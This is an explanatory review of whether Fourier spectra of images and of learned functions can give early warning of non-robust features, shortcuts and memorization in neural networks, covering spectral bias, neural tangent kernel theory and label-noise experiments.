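# Frequency analysis as an early warning of non-robust features in neural networks

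## Two kinds of frequency, and what counts as an early warning

Frequency analysis breaks a signal into waves and measures the strength of each. Engineers have long used it on sound, radio and images, and since the late 2010s machine-learning researchers have also applied it to neural networks, the trainable functions behind modern image recognition and language software. A network learns by adjusting its weights, a large set of internal numbers, until its outputs match the labels on a set of training examples. Developers then check it on a test set, usually a random portion of the same data that they held back. A network can pass that check and still have learned the wrong thing. It may have memorized individual examples, or it may rely on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in that data, or on a pattern so faint that a tiny change to the input erases it. Researchers hope to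 detect such faults in a spectrum, the list of wave strengths, before conditions arise in which the network fails.

In this work, "frequency" can refer to a property of the image or a property of the network, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

### Waves in an image

Take a strip of four pixels with brightness (3, 1, 3, 1). Its average is 2, and around that average it goes up by 1, down by 1, up by 1 and down by 1. The strip is therefore a constant part (2, 2, 2, 2) plus an alternating part (1, −1, 1, −1). The discrete Fourier transform does this sorting for any list of numbers. For a strip of $N$ pixels it computes, for each whole number $k$ from 0 to $N-1$,

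$$X_k = \sum_{m=1}^{N} x_m \, e^{-2\pi i k (m-1)/N},$$

which measures how well the strip lines up with a wave that completes $k$ cycles across it. (The complex exponential is a compact way to write a cosine and a sine together.) For the four-pixel strip the results are 8, 0, 4 and 0. Dividing by the number of pixels gives 2 for the constant part and 1 for the alternating part, with nothing at one cycle. Four pixels cannot hold a wave faster than the alternating one, so $k=3$ is just the one-cycle wave run backwards. Adding the waves up again restores the strip exactly.

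A low-pass filter takes the transform, sets the high frequencies to zero and transforms back. Here it leaves (2, 2, 2, 2). A high-pass filter keeps the other part, (1, −1, 1, −1). In a photograph the waves run in two directions, and the usual low-pass filter, used in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021), keeps every frequency within a chosen radius of zero. A small radius preserves broad shading but loses fine texture and sharp edges. Image frequency is how fast brightness or colour varies across the image.

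Fine detail in a photograph can lead a classifier to the right answer or the wrong one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, filtered this detail out of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared an ordinary classifier with one that had undergone adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to teach a classifier to resist them. On the images that only the ordinary classifier got right, a filter of radius 30 cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. On the images that only the adversarially trained classifier got right, a filter of radius 50 raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from zero to 31.8%.

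### The frequency of a function

Function frequency is how fast a network's output varies as its input changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call it response frequency in *Frequency Principle* and distinguish it from image frequency. A 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit, for example, is a single point in input space with 784 coordinates, and moving that point slightly can change the network's output a little or a lot.

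The four-pixel strip is enough to show that the two frequencies can disagree completely. Consider the classifier

$$f(x) = \frac{x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4}{4},$$

which picks one class when $f$ is positive and the other when it is negative. It returns 1 for (3, 1, 3, 1), −1 for (1, 3, 1, 3), and 0 for the filtered strip (2, 2, 2, 2). It also returns 0 for a one-cycle wave such as (1, 0, −1, 0). The output depends on the highest image frequency and on nothing else. Yet $f$ is linear: raise the first pixel by 0.1 and the output rises by 0.025, whatever the other pixels are. Short of a constant, no function varies more smoothly.

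For the reverse case, let $b$ be the average brightness of the strip and let $g(x) = \sin(100b)$. This function depends only on the lowest image frequency, so low-pass filtering the strip does not change its output, but the output goes through a full cycle every time the average brightness rises by about 0.06.

The literature sometimes conflates the two kinds of frequency. Li and colleagues define both, then describe networks as learning low frequencies first in both senses. The term spectral bias properly refers to function frequency and means that networks fit slow variation before fast. In *Spectral methods*, Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) point out a similar source of confusion in convolutional networks, the standard design for images. The filters in these networks shape the spectrum of the image, not that of the function the network computes.

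Function frequency is also harder to measure than image frequency. A laptop can compute the Fourier transform of an image, but a network's full spectrum is infeasible to compute because the number of possible frequencies grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Researchers therefore sample it. Xu and colleagues looked along one direction at a time, starting with the direction in which the training images differ most. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, blended one image gradually into another, typically in 50 to 100 steps, and took the Fourier transform of the network's outputs along the way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the more accurate networks showed higher frequencies on paths between classes and lower frequencies on paths within a class. This makes sense because a good classifier has to change its answer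 somewhere between two classes. A high function frequency is therefore not a fault in itself, and a single average over all paths could hide the difference between the two kinds of path.

"Spectral" also has a meaning unrelated to waves. The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches certain directions, and the list of them is called its spectrum. A matrix that doubles one coordinate and halves another has the spectrum 2 and ½. Researchers compute such spectra for a network's weights and for matrices of gradients, which training uses to adjust those weights. Evidence that an eigenvalue spectrum predicts failure is not evidence about Fourier spectra. Both meanings can appear in one paper. Li and colleagues, for example, plot Fourier spectra of images from networks that use "spectral normalization", which rescales a weight matrix by its greatest stretch.

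### Three faults that can come apart

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give the wrong answer. High function frequency could explain these errors, because a small change in the input can greatly change an output that oscillates quickly. Xu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may be a case of this. But Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave too much like linear functions.

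The toy classifier shows how a linear function can be fragile. If every strip in one class is (2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9) and every strip in the other is (1.9, 2.1, 1.9, 2.1), then $f$ outputs 0.1 and −0.1 and classifies every strip correctly. Shifting each pixel of the first strip by 0.15 in the harmful direction gives (1.95, 2.05, 1.95, 2.05) and lowers the output to −0.05. The answer flips because the four small changes add up, even though $f$ does not oscillate anywhere.

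Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supplied the definition of a non-robust feature that most later work uses. A feature is any function from inputs to numbers, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. A feature $\phi$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change $\delta$ in a permitted set $\Delta$:

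$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. In the toy example, the rescaled feature $10f$ has a usefulness of 1. The worst shift of 0.15 per pixel lowers that to −0.5, so the feature is non-robust. If shifts are limited to 0.05 per pixel, the worst case is +0.5 and the same feature is robust. Robustness therefore depends on which changes are permitted. The definition doesn't mention frequency of either kind, so when Zhang and colleagues describe non-robust features as "subtle, high-frequency patterns", they are making an empirical claim that could be true of some datasets and false of others.

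Non-robust features can generalise well to ordinary test data, so ordinary test accuracy does not expose them. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a random target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Networks trained on it still scored 63.3% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the original images scored 95.3% and 96.6% respectively.

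Not every adversarial example exploits a non-robust feature. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack on one network also changed the outputs of four others that differed only in their random starting weights. Many of the weakest attacks did not carry over. The team calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. When they built attacks designed not to carry over, ordinary cropping, flipping and colour changes returned about 86% of the images to their correct label, while images from standard attacks kept the wrong label about 95% of the time after the same changes. A warning based on fragile patterns in the data would not be expected to catch these bugs.

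A shortcut is an easily learned cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the cow is on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to tell hospitals apart, in part from a metal token visible on the scans, and combined that with each hospital's pneumonia rate. It did well until it was used on scans from new hospitals. They argue that a random test set doesn't expose such shortcuts because it contains the same grass and the same tokens, so a high score brings "a false sense of security".

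Grass is a strong enough pattern that an attacker with a small budget cannot easily remove it. Shortcuts like this can survive the changes that destroy non-robust features, and training a network to resist attacks may make it rely on them more. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, replaced image backgrounds with ones from random classes. Accuracy fell by 9.7% in relative terms for an ordinary network and by 18.9% for one with strong adversarial training. They argue that an attacker can use the whole budget on the object if the network relies only on the object, but must spread it if the network also uses the background. When they added a class-related colour tint to CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose as long as the test images kept the tint. However, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial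 Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found in theory and on synthetic data that perturbing the training inputs can reduce reliance on a shortcut if the attack limits the change to each coordinate separately and the shortcut is only moderately tied to the label.

Memorization means fitting details of individual training examples, including wrong labels, that do not carry over to new data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made the idea measurable by asking what happens when training leaves the example out:

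$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\,h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ in training}\,] - \Pr[\,h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out}\,],$$

where $h$ is the resulting network. An example that the network gets right 95% of the time with training on it, and 10% of the time without, scores 0.85. The expected average of these scores equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. So ordinary testing does reveal memorization in bulk, unlike the other two faults, though it cannot say which examples are involved.

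The score also picks up useful memorization. Real datasets contain many rare kinds of example, and a network that sees one kind only once has to memorize that example's label to have any chance of classifying the next one correctly. In Feldman's worked case of 50,000 samples, about 17% appear only once, and a learner that fails to fit them ends up about 7% worse than the best possible. The score also misses memorization of near-duplicates, because removing one leaves the other in the training set. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead measures how accurately networks can predict random labels for their training images, and reports no correlation with Feldman's scores. Any claim that a spectrum tracks memorization therefore needs to specify the measure of memorization.

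The faults can also make each other worse. According to *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), a misleading cue does the most harm when the network can also memorize. Such a network labels most cows by the grass around them and memorizes the few on beaches. Its training error then reaches zero, so no error is left to make it learn what a cow looks like.

### What a warning has to do

Developers can already look for shortcuts by testing on out-of-distribution data, which is drawn from different conditions than the training data. Geirhos and colleagues want such tests to become routine. But someone has to guess which cue will fail, then collect and label new images. A spectral measurement is worth adding if it works without labels from the failure conditions. It can use labels from the ordinary test set, since the developer already has them.

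The measurement also has to be made before the failure. It could be a curve that engineers monitor during training or a check on the finished network before release. Much of the research compares the spectra of networks already known to be robust or non-robust. This is a good way to find candidate signals, but it doesn't by itself show that they can predict whether a new network will be robust.

For a score to count as a forecast, researchers must fix its threshold in advance. If they choose it after seeing which networks failed, a useless score can look impressive. They also need to know how often the score gives false alarms to decide whether to use it. Suppose 10 networks in 100 will fail, and a score flags 8 of those 10 along with one in five of the sound ones. That is 18 false alarms and 8 correct ones. A team with easy follow-up tests might accept this rate, while another might not.

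The score must also add something to plain test accuracy, which is the requirement easiest to overlook. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and loss of contrast, to ImageNet test images at five levels of severity. The benchmark measures average performance, whereas adversarial tests measure the worst case. They ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test a network on corruptions it was not trained on. When Moayeri and colleagues ran their twenty adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C, accuracy there was a roughly constant fraction of ordinary accuracy. Across networks like those, a spectral score could appear to predict corruption robustness while only tracking test accuracy, which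 every developer already has. The same networks did worse than their ordinary accuracy implied on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unfamiliar settings and poses, so a warning could still predict something that test accuracy does not. A fair test of the score would compare networks with equal test accuracy, some of which later fail.

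## Why networks fit low frequencies first

Spectral bias is the main reason to hope that a spectrum could give early warning. If networks do fit slow variation first, they should learn details that change abruptly from one input to the next, such as wrong labels, late in training, and those details should show up at high function frequencies. Whether a developer can rely on that order depends on what causes it and what can change it.

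### Fitting a sum of waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) named the bias and gave its best-known demonstration in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They summed ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 cycles between 0 and 1, and trained a six-layer network to reproduce the sum from 200 evenly spaced points. Because the input is a single number, they could compute the network's full spectrum throughout training. The network fitted the 5-cycle wave first, then progressively higher frequencies. In another run, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The network still fitted the slow waves first, even though a missing 50-cycle wave now added 100 times as much to the squared error as a missing 5-cycle wave.

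Rahaman and colleagues also shifted all the weights of trained networks slightly in a random direction. The fast waves in the output broke down under shifts that the slow waves survived. They infer that a fast wave needs many finely tuned weights to work together. However, this experiment tested fragility to changes in the weights, not to the changes in the input that create adversarial examples.

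Their explanation starts from the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit in a network applies to its input. They used the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and its high frequencies come from the creases where the pieces meet. For a network with $d$ inputs, the strength of the Fourier transform falls with frequency $k$ as $k^{-(d+1)}$ in almost every direction, and as slowly as $k^{-2}$ in a few. The transform also has an upper bound that grows with the weights. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, enlarges them only gradually, so high frequencies should appear later. This argument makes the delay plausible but doesn't prove it, because an upper bound limits the strength of high frequencies without determining when they appear.

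Xu, Zhang and colleagues found the same order independently at about the same time and called it the frequency principle. Belis and colleagues point out that the two groups measured it differently. Rahaman's group computed individual Fourier coefficients of the network, while Xu's compared the average training error in the low and high parts of the spectrum.

*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) reviews a simple calculation that shows why networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, fit low frequencies first. In a network with one hidden layer, the part of the gradient that comes from frequency $k$ contains the factor $e^{-\pi k/(2|w|)}$, where $w$ is the weight on a unit's input. For a weight of 0.5, this factor is about 535 times smaller at $k=3$ than at $k=1$, and the gap is smaller for larger weights.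 Networks usually start with small weights, so low frequencies dominate the early training steps.

### The calculation for very wide networks

The most exact account of the bias applies to very wide networks. Take training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with targets $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and let $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ be the network's current error on example $i$. Gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors moves the weights $\theta$ according to

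$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \, \nabla_\theta f(x_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Changing the weights to correct one example also changes the output on the others. By the chain rule, the error on example $j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{de_j}{dt} = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} K_{ji}\, e_i, \qquad K_{ji} = \nabla_\theta f(x_j) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two examples is large when a weight change that raises the network's output on one also raises it on the other.

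In a very wide network, each weight has to move only a tiny distance for the network to fit the data. The gradients barely change, so $K$ stays almost constant, and researchers call this regime lazy training. With $K$ constant, the errors separate into independent parts, one for each eigenvector $v_k$, a pattern of errors that $K$ rescales by its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ without changing its shape. The size $a_k$ of each part shrinks exponentially:

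$$a_k(t) = a_k(0)\, e^{-\eta \lambda_k t}.$$

Two examples are enough to show why slow variation wins. Suppose that they are similar inputs, so that

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the network's output is too high by the same amount on both examples, the error is (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8. If it is too high on one and too low on the other by the same amount, the error is (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2. The shared error shrinks nine times as fast because both examples push the weights in the same direction, whereas the updates from opposite errors nearly cancel. Low-frequency errors therefore shrink faster than high-frequency ones, because neighbouring inputs mostly share a low-frequency error, while a high-frequency error alternates between them.

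When the inputs are evenly spaced around a circle, $K$ depends only on the angle between two inputs, and its eigenvectors are exactly the sines and cosines. The index $k$ then counts cycles around the circle, so it is a function frequency. If, for example, $\lambda_k = 1/k^2$ and $\eta = 1$, the error at frequency $k$ falls to 1% of its original size when $e^{-t/k^2} = 0.01$, or $t = 4.6\,k^2$. This takes 4.6 time units at $k=1$ and 460 at $k=10$. When the one-cycle wave is 99% fitted, the ten-cycle error still has more than 95% of its original size. Raising the learning rate speeds up every part by the same factor, so the ratio between these times stays the same, and too high a rate makes the steps overshoot and training diverge.

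### How much slower high frequencies are

The inverse-square rule closely matches results for ReLU networks. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) calculated the eigenvalues for a wide two-layer ReLU network with data spread evenly on a circle. For odd $k$ from 3 upwards they are $1/(\pi^2 k^2)$, and for even $k$ they approach the same value, so training time grows as $k^2$. The team then trained real networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. Training time grew as $k^{1.94}$ for a two-layer network and one with five hidden layers, and as $k^{2.11}$ for a ten-layer network with skip connections, which let signals bypass layers.

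In the same paper, a network learning the sum of a 4-cycle and a 14-cycle wave fitted the 4-cycle wave after 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, but fitted the whole sum only after about 22,000. That is about 440 times as long, whereas the eigenvalues predict about 15 times. The single-wave tests are better evidence for the rate because they use the same stopping rule throughout.

Networks do not always fit lower frequencies first. If the units lack an adjustable constant (a "bias" in another sense of the word), the eigenvalues for all odd frequencies from 3 upwards are zero. Such a network can learn a 4-cycle wave but cannot represent a 3-cycle one.

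Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that for inputs on a sphere, the nonzero eigenvalues of a two-layer ReLU network without those constants fall as $k^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates, one more than the dimension of the surface. The rate is $k^{-2}$ for a circle, which has two coordinates, and $k^{-3}$ for an ordinary sphere, which has three. With the constants included, Basri and colleagues measured training times on the sphere that grew as $k^{2.87}$ for a shallow network and $k^{3.13}$ for a deep one. According to *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020), adding the constants removes the zeros, and the eigenvalues fall no faster than $k^{-d}$ at any depth. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) connects such eigenvalues to the speed of gradient descent in each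 direction for two-layer networks.

The exponent depends on the set on which the data lie, not on the number of coordinates used to describe it. When Basri and colleagues tested deep networks on the circle placed at a random angle in a 30-dimensional space, the exponent stayed near 2. An exponent of 784 would make all but the lowest-frequency functions practically unlearnable for a picture with 784 pixels, but photographs and digits do not spread evenly over a sphere in pixel space.

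The shape of that set also matters. If the data lie along a curve that zigzags ten times between left and right, horizontal position is a linear function of the input and therefore easy to learn, yet it goes through ten cycles along the curve. Rahaman and colleagues found, in theory and experiment, that networks learn high frequencies along the data more easily when the data's shape is more complex. A claim about a function's frequency should therefore specify the path along which the function varies.

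### Density, activation functions and optimizers

Real data are denser in some regions than in others. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) divided a circle into regions of different density and proved that a network learns a wave of frequency $k$ in time at most proportional to $k^2/p^*$, where $p^*$ is the lowest density on the circle. Their experiments on spheres in $d$-dimensional space suggest $k^d/p^*$. Within each region, the frequency the network can fit in a given time grows with the square root of the density, so in the time it takes to fit 5 cycles in a sparse region, it can fit 10 in a region four times as dense. In one example, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the low-frequency part where data were scarce, and by then it had fitted most of the high-frequency part where data were plentiful.

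A network can therefore underfit one region while fitting noise in another, and a single spectrum averaged over all inputs would hide the difference. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) extended the proof of spectral bias to more general cases of uneven data.

Changing the activation function can remove the bias. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) replaced the ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and is zero everywhere else. A ReLU unit affects the output at every input beyond its crease, while a Hat unit affects it only over a short interval. For a simplified network with $n$ units and fixed input weights, they proved that the ratio of the fastest to the slowest learning rate grows as $n^4$ with the ReLU but stays bounded with a suitably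 narrow Hat. With 100 units, the ReLU ratio is on the order of 100 million.

Hong and colleagues then trained networks with 8,000 units on a sum of waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The ReLU and tanh networks learned the waves in order from lowest to highest frequency, and the Hat network did not. However, the Hat network started with weights eight times as large on average, and the tanh calculation suggests that large weights alone weaken the bias. The eigenvalue proof is therefore stronger evidence than the experiment. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) argues that the creases in ReLU networks already weaken the bias. This fits the formulas above, in which high frequencies fade more slowly for the ReLU (as a power of $k$) than for tanh (exponentially).

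The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how much faster a network fits low frequencies. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Levenberg-Marquardt method, which rescales each step using the estimated curvature of the error surface. In the wide-network theory, this method replaces the rate $\lambda$ with $\lambda/(\mu+\lambda)$, where the user sets $\mu$. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 and $\mu = 0.01$, the rates become 0.99 and 0.5, so the gap between them shrinks from a hundredfold to about twofold.

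Optimizers that use curvature do not always remove the bias. Xu and colleagues report in their 2025 review that it also appears with quasi-Newton methods, which estimate curvature. Removing the bias is not necessarily an improvement either. In tests by Jiang and colleagues on handwritten digits, networks trained with Levenberg-Marquardt ended with lower test accuracy than those trained with ordinary optimizers.

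### The main directions of the data

The kernel's eigenvectors are waves only in special cases, such as when the data is evenly spread. In general, a network learns fastest along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and both depend on the training set.

For example, suppose that each of the four-pixel strips mixes a uniform brightness with an alternating pattern, in amounts that vary independently around zero. A linear network learns one weight for each pattern, and gradient descent corrects each weight at a rate proportional to that pattern's variance in the training data. If the alternating pattern has four times the variance of the brightness, the network learns the alternating pattern's weight four times as fast, so it learns the highest image frequency first. Function frequency cannot explain this order, because the output depends linearly on both patterns.

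Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, proved that deep linear networks with wide hidden layers learn exponentially faster along the larger principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. These directions depend only on the inputs, whereas spectral bias concerns the learned function, which also depends on the labels.

In photographs, the principal components resemble waves, because the statistics of a photograph are roughly the same everywhere in the frame. The low-frequency waves also account for most of the variance. A network trained on photographs may therefore learn low image frequencies first, but this would be a result of the photographs and might not happen with other data. Hacohen and Weinshall found that the order in which linear networks learn individual images correlates strongly with the order in standard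 convolutional networks. When they equalised the variance in all directions, the order became less similar across networks, though some similarity remained. They suggest that the raw data are the main influence at the start of training and that other factors gradually replace them.

In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) demonstrated the role of variance by changing only the training inputs. They trained networks to solve the Poisson equation, a standard physics equation whose solution is smoother than its input. For a linear network, the error at frequency $k$ shrinks as $e^{-\sigma_k^2 t}$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of that wave in the inputs and $t$ is training time. When this variance fell as $k^{-4}$, the network learned the ten-cycle wave 10,000 times more slowly than the one-cycle wave. When all waves had equal variance,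 it learned them at the same rate, even though the correct answers were still smoother than the inputs.

They also found that relative error can suggest spectral bias where there is none. Their ordinary nonlinear networks ended up with about the same error at every frequency, while the true solution was weaker at higher frequencies. If the error is 0.001 at every frequency and the true strength is $1/k^2$, the relative error is 0.1% at $k=1$, 10% at $k=10$ and more than 100% beyond $k=31$, even though the network learned no frequency more slowly than another. Anyone who monitors relative error during training could mistake this for low frequencies being learned first. This does not explain away the original finding, because in the run by Rahaman and colleagues with amplitudes that rose with frequency, an equal error at every frequency would have made the low frequencies look worst.

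In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) recast spectral bias as a bias toward the dataset's main modes, or strongest patterns of variation. They studied the limit of extremely wide and deep networks whose starting weights preserve the similarity between inputs from layer to layer, and proved that the neural tangent kernel is then proportional to the similarity between inputs at the last layer. If the last-layer similarity stays close to the similarity between the original inputs, the network learns fastest along the data's main modes.

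Those modes need not be slow. In their example, a one-dimensional input first passes through a layer of sine waves whose frequencies cluster around $\omega_0$ with spread $\sigma$. The eigenvalue for function frequency $\omega$ is then

$$\lambda(\omega) \propto e^{-(\omega-\omega_0)^2/2\sigma^2} + e^{-(\omega+\omega_0)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

When the cluster is centred on zero, the network has the usual preference for low frequencies. With $\omega_0 = 10$ and $\sigma = 3$, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is about 130 times that at frequency 0, so the network learns the higher frequency first. The proof requires a smooth, bounded activation function, which excludes the ReLU. The experiments used fully connected networks, mostly with sine activations. The proof establishes that the order can reverse, but not how often it does so in deployed networks.

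It would be convenient to treat all of this as one rule, that networks learn simple things first. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that spectral bias and a bias toward simple statistics are not straightforward generalisations of each other. Networks tend to learn the differences between class averages first, then how pairs of input values vary together, then more intricate relationships. That order refers to statistics of the data, while spectral bias refers to the Fourier decomposition of the learned function. (Low sensitivity, a preference for outputs that few small input changes can alter, is yet another notion of simplicity, proposed for the transformers behind language models.)

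Biderman and colleagues raise a possible common cause: networks may favour patterns that occur unusually often, and natural data may contain many slow and statistically simple ones. The results for linear networks fit this idea. The rising-amplitude experiment is harder to reconcile with it, because the network learned the fast waves last even though they were the strongest part of the target.

### From function frequency to images

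The proofs mostly concern regression, in which a network learns numerical targets by minimising squared error, and networks so wide that the kernel stays fixed. Basri and colleagues found that training time grew similarly, as $k^{2.34}$, with the loss function that classifiers normally use, but their data again lay on a circle. Bietti and Mairal note that it is unclear whether the best deep networks train in the lazy regime, though there is some evidence that this regime matters early in training. Rahaman and colleagues could not compute ordinary Fourier coefficients for handwritten digits, so they used the eigenvectors of a standard similarity measure between images, and found that the network still learned the slowly varying patterns first.

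Within those limits, it is reasonable to expect networks to learn high function frequencies late. The same reasoning does not apply to image frequency. A network could easily learn the linear four-pixel classifier $f$, which uses only the highest image frequency, but $\sin(100b)$ would be extremely hard to fit, even though it uses only the lowest. Spectral bias is therefore consistent with some trained classifiers learning high image frequencies first.

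A feature learned early can still be unsafe, since small shifts can reverse the answer of that same linear classifier. Bietti and Mairal also showed how weak the smoothness guarantee is for wide two-layer ReLU networks. For inputs of length 1, a change of size $r$ can alter the output by up to $\sqrt{r} + 2r$ times the function's norm, which is the theory's measure of its complexity. At $r = 0.01$ and a norm of 1, the bound is 0.12, twelve times the size of the change. Networks of finite width may not satisfy even this bound, and they suggest that the discrepancy may be one source of adversarial examples.

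## Memorization and the frequency of the learned function

A network that has memorized a wrong label gives a different answer at the mislabelled example than at the points around it. This sharp local change requires high frequencies in the learned function. Suppose that, on eight evenly spaced points along a line through input space, the network outputs 1 at the mislabelled example and 0 at the other seven. The Fourier transform of (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has the same strength at every frequency, whereas a smooth rise and fall along the line has most of its strength at the lowest frequencies. Because of spectral bias, the high frequencies should stay weak until memorization begins, so an engineer who monitors them could stop training in time.

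How sharply the network's output must change to fit a wrong label depends on the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If that distance is large, the output can change gradually, and fitting the wrong label adds little high-frequency content. Photographs usually lie far apart in pixel space, so only experiments can show how strong the high-frequency signal is.

### Sampling a function along lines

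Since a network's full spectrum is out of reach, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2020), in *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs*, drew a short line through each example $x$ in a random direction $v$ of length 1. They evaluated the network at 128 evenly spaced points from $x - 0.5v$ to $x + 0.5v$ and took the Fourier transform of the outputs. Averaging the squared strength at frequency $k$ over all classes and about 500 examples gives $A_k$, and the score is its share of the total on a logarithmic scale:

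$$R_k = \log \frac{A_k}{\sum_j A_j}.$$

The lines are very short. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), each between 0 and 1. A shift of 0.5 spread over all of them changes a typical number by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The score therefore measures how much the output varies very close to an example.

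They transformed the logits, the raw class scores, rather than the probabilities computed from them. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant leaves the predicted classes and the shares $R_k$ unchanged, but it would distort a spectrum of probabilities. The method needs no labels. It gave nearly the same result on training and test images, so a developer could use it without holding any data back.

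Fridovich-Keil and colleagues sampled much longer paths, which run between real images. For CIFAR-10 they used 2,000 pairs of images from the same class and 9,000 pairs from different classes, and measured the fraction of the Fourier strength above a fixed frequency. They checked the method on artificial functions of known frequency, and the measured fraction rose with the true frequency.

A discrete Fourier transform treats the line as one period of a repeating signal, which can inflate the measured frequency. On a path from a cat to a dog, the output for "cat" starts near 1 and ends near 0. The jump back to the start registers as high frequency, even if the output changed smoothly along the path. Paths between classes will therefore score somewhat higher than paths within a class for any accurate network.

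Their other method measures which frequencies a network can learn. They added a wave to the training labels, so that the target probability of the correct class rose or fell with the image's position in input space. They then checked whether the network reproduced the wave on held-out images. Networks learned low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not learn the highest-frequency waves within 250 epochs, which confirms spectral bias in modern image classifiers. Wider networks fitted a given wave more easily.

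This method also combines the two kinds of frequency in one experiment. The wave's speed is a function frequency, and the direction it runs in can be a pattern of any image frequency. For waves of equal speed, networks more easily learned those that ran along low (but nonzero) image frequencies, perhaps because photographs vary most in those directions. But each test requires training a new network on altered labels, so the method cannot monitor an existing network.

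### Wrong labels and the second descent

Zhang, Xiong and Wu tested the hopeful argument directly. They trained VGG and ResNet, two standard kinds of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They shuffled 10% of the training labels and trained for 1,000 epochs.

At first the test error fell quickly, and the networks did not reproduce the shuffled labels. Then they began to fit those labels, the test error rose a little, and the share of high frequencies increased rapidly, which is consistent with the argument. But with more training the test error peaked and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The share of high frequencies also fell, even though the networks still reproduced the shuffled labels.

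To find out why, Zhang, Xiong and Wu built a toy problem with two perpendicular line segments in three-dimensional space, one for each class. Each segment had 51 training points, and one point had the wrong label. Along the segment containing the mislabeled point, the network kept adding high frequencies to fit that point. Along a line crossing this segment at right angles, the output became flatter once the network had fitted the point. The flattening improves predictions for inputs off the training data, which would explain the second fall in test error. It would also explain the misleading score, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions almost always leads away from the data, so measurements along short random lines mostly pick up the flattening and miss the spike at the mislabeled point.

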